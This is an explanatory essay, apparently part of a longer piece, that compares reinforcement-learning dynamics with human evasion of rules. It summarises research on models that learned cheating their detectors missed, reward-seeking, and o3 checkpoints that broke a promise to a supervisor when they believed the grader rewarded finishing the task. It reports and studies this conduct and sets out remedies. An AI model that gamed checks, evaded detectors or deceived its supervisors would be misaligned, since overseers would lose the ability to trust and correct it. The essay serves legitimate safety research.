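A trait that the grader never rewards can still spread if it tends to accompany something the grader does reward. Soubki and colleagues call this *hitchhiking*. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic with someone's suggested answer in the prompt. The grader rewarded only correct answers, whether or not they matched the suggestion. The researchers varied how often the suggestions were right, from 10 to 90 per cent, and measured how far *wrong* suggestions swayed the model. The equation closely tracked how this tendency changed during training.

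In a simpler simulation, Soubki and colleagues gave a program 16 possible responses to each of 512 prompts. Traits associated with high reward became more common, and those associated with low reward became rarer. A trait that no response displayed could not spread, however much reward it would have earned, just as nobody could copy a smuggling route that no one had tried. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* draws the practical lesson that reward can act only on what a model tries during training.

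In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations asked more broadly why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning and which training pressures are responsible. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies those pressures, and they tested it on several training set-ups. They hope developers can use it to find what makes a bad trait spread and remove the cause.

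Training against one exploit can make a related one more common. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) describes experiments in which models could score well by cheating but were penalised when an imperfect detector caught them. Models with between 135 million and 8 billion parameters learned to cheat in ways the detector missed. This can happen without a plan. If a model already cheats in two ways and only one is penalised, training will make the other relatively more common, as arrests on route A did for route B.

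### Whether the trained model plans

Selection can produce things that plan, as natural selection produced people, so the fact that training selects among behaviours does not settle whether the trained model has aims. The model might reason about what the grader will reward and act accordingly. *Physics of RL*, which sets out a toy mathematical model of training, describes the opposite extreme, a model that could in principle earn high reward by memorising a table of good actions for every training task, without representing reward at all.

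*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) uses *cognitive pattern* to mean a computation inside an AI system that influences its actions. These patterns gain or lose influence through selection. Both a reflex and a habit of reasoning about graders can be cognitive patterns. The term is useful for describing training, but it leaves open whether a given model has aims.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested that question experimentally in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers had to change what the model believed to tell them apart.

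In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders prefer finishing the task. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

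The models came from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The table shows how often each model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later model's behaviour depended far more on what it believed about the grader. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend when they gave the grader and the model's users or developers opposite preferences on harmless points of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tests, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied between sets. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, the results changed little.

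The researchers checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a known party, and it correctly identified that party. But the main effect may not be general. In December 2026, vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an openly documented model.

This is close to the experiment that nobody could run on the householders of Ludlow. A false report of a police patrol would make a real smuggler change route, but a false report about where the petrol is would not affect Alchian's drivers, because they never reconsider their routes. The later o3 model resembles the smuggler in this respect, which is good evidence that its behaviour depended on something like a belief. The result does not show whether the model valued reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, a distinction the researchers' definition deliberately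 leaves out.

It also doesn't show how far ahead the model planned. A comment on *Physics of RL* points out that foresight is separate from whether a system treats its grader as part of the world it can influence. Suppose an AI health coach earns reward when its user's heart rate and step count look good. It could end up frightening the user equally in either of two ways. It might plan from the start to frighten the user into exercising, or it might frighten the user slightly by accident, receive more reward, and become steadily more threatening without ever having a plan.

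*Physics of RL* also hypothesises about when training will favour reward-seeking. Reasoning about the grader may help on every task, while a trick that works on one task is of little use on the next. In the toy model, adding more varied tasks therefore makes training more likely to favour reward-seeking, provided that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as task-specific tricks do. The post warns against taking the details seriously. If the hypothesis is right, selection over a wide enough range of tasks tends to produce models that represent what they are being graded on, and the selection-based and intention-based explanations of their behaviour will both be true.

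### Remedies

A government can threaten penalties and pursue the designers of the schemes if people get round a rule because they have studied it. If selection alone produces the circumvention, threats have no effect because nobody takes them into account, so the government must change which strategies are profitable or available.

New York penalised some countries' diplomats for illegal parking as a warning to the rest. The warning could work only because the other diplomats understood it. Drivers like Alchian's, who choose their roads at random, would not have responded to a warning, so the city would have had to remove the offending cars one at a time.

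Pursuing the designers of schemes makes sense on both accounts. On the aggregated-intention account, they are the people most responsible. On the selection-based account, they are a source of variation, and a scheme that nobody invents cannot spread. But once other firms have copied a tax shelter, punishing its inventor will not remove the copies. And if rivals want the same fees, another firm will design the next shelter.

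Changing the payoffs also appeals to both sides. In the first round of the smuggling example, the police catch about 45 per cent of all smugglers, and nearly all of those caught are on route A. If the police caught 45 per cent on every route instead, copying the survivors would not favour any route, so each route's share would stay the same. A smuggler who planned carefully would have no reason to switch either. Catching that many on every route would take more officers; with the same number, the police would catch a smaller share on each route. Similarly, a tax that rose smoothly with the value of a house would have given nobody a reason to stop at nine windows.

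Another remedy is to permit only listed actions instead of banning listed ones. Yudkowsky recommends this for AI systems, since any list of bans leaves out options the designers have not imagined. It works against both planners and blind searches because new strategies are forbidden by default, but this also blocks useful new actions. People can also describe forbidden things falsely to fit the list, as the householders did when they passed off living rooms as granaries.

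How to correct a trained AI system depends partly on whether the system represents its grader. If it does not, changing the rewards will change its behaviour, though an incomplete list of penalties will still favour whatever it omits. If it does, Højmark and colleagues warn that punishing bad behaviour may only teach the system what the grader rewards in a particular setting, without changing its underlying preferences. They cite earlier work in which alignment training generalised less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

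In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) confine what a model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters and delete those parameters after training, rather than penalizing the cheating. In small models with simple detectors, this could also prevent cheating that the detectors had missed. A tax authority has no equivalent, because the people who designed a tax shelter still know how to design one after it is closed.
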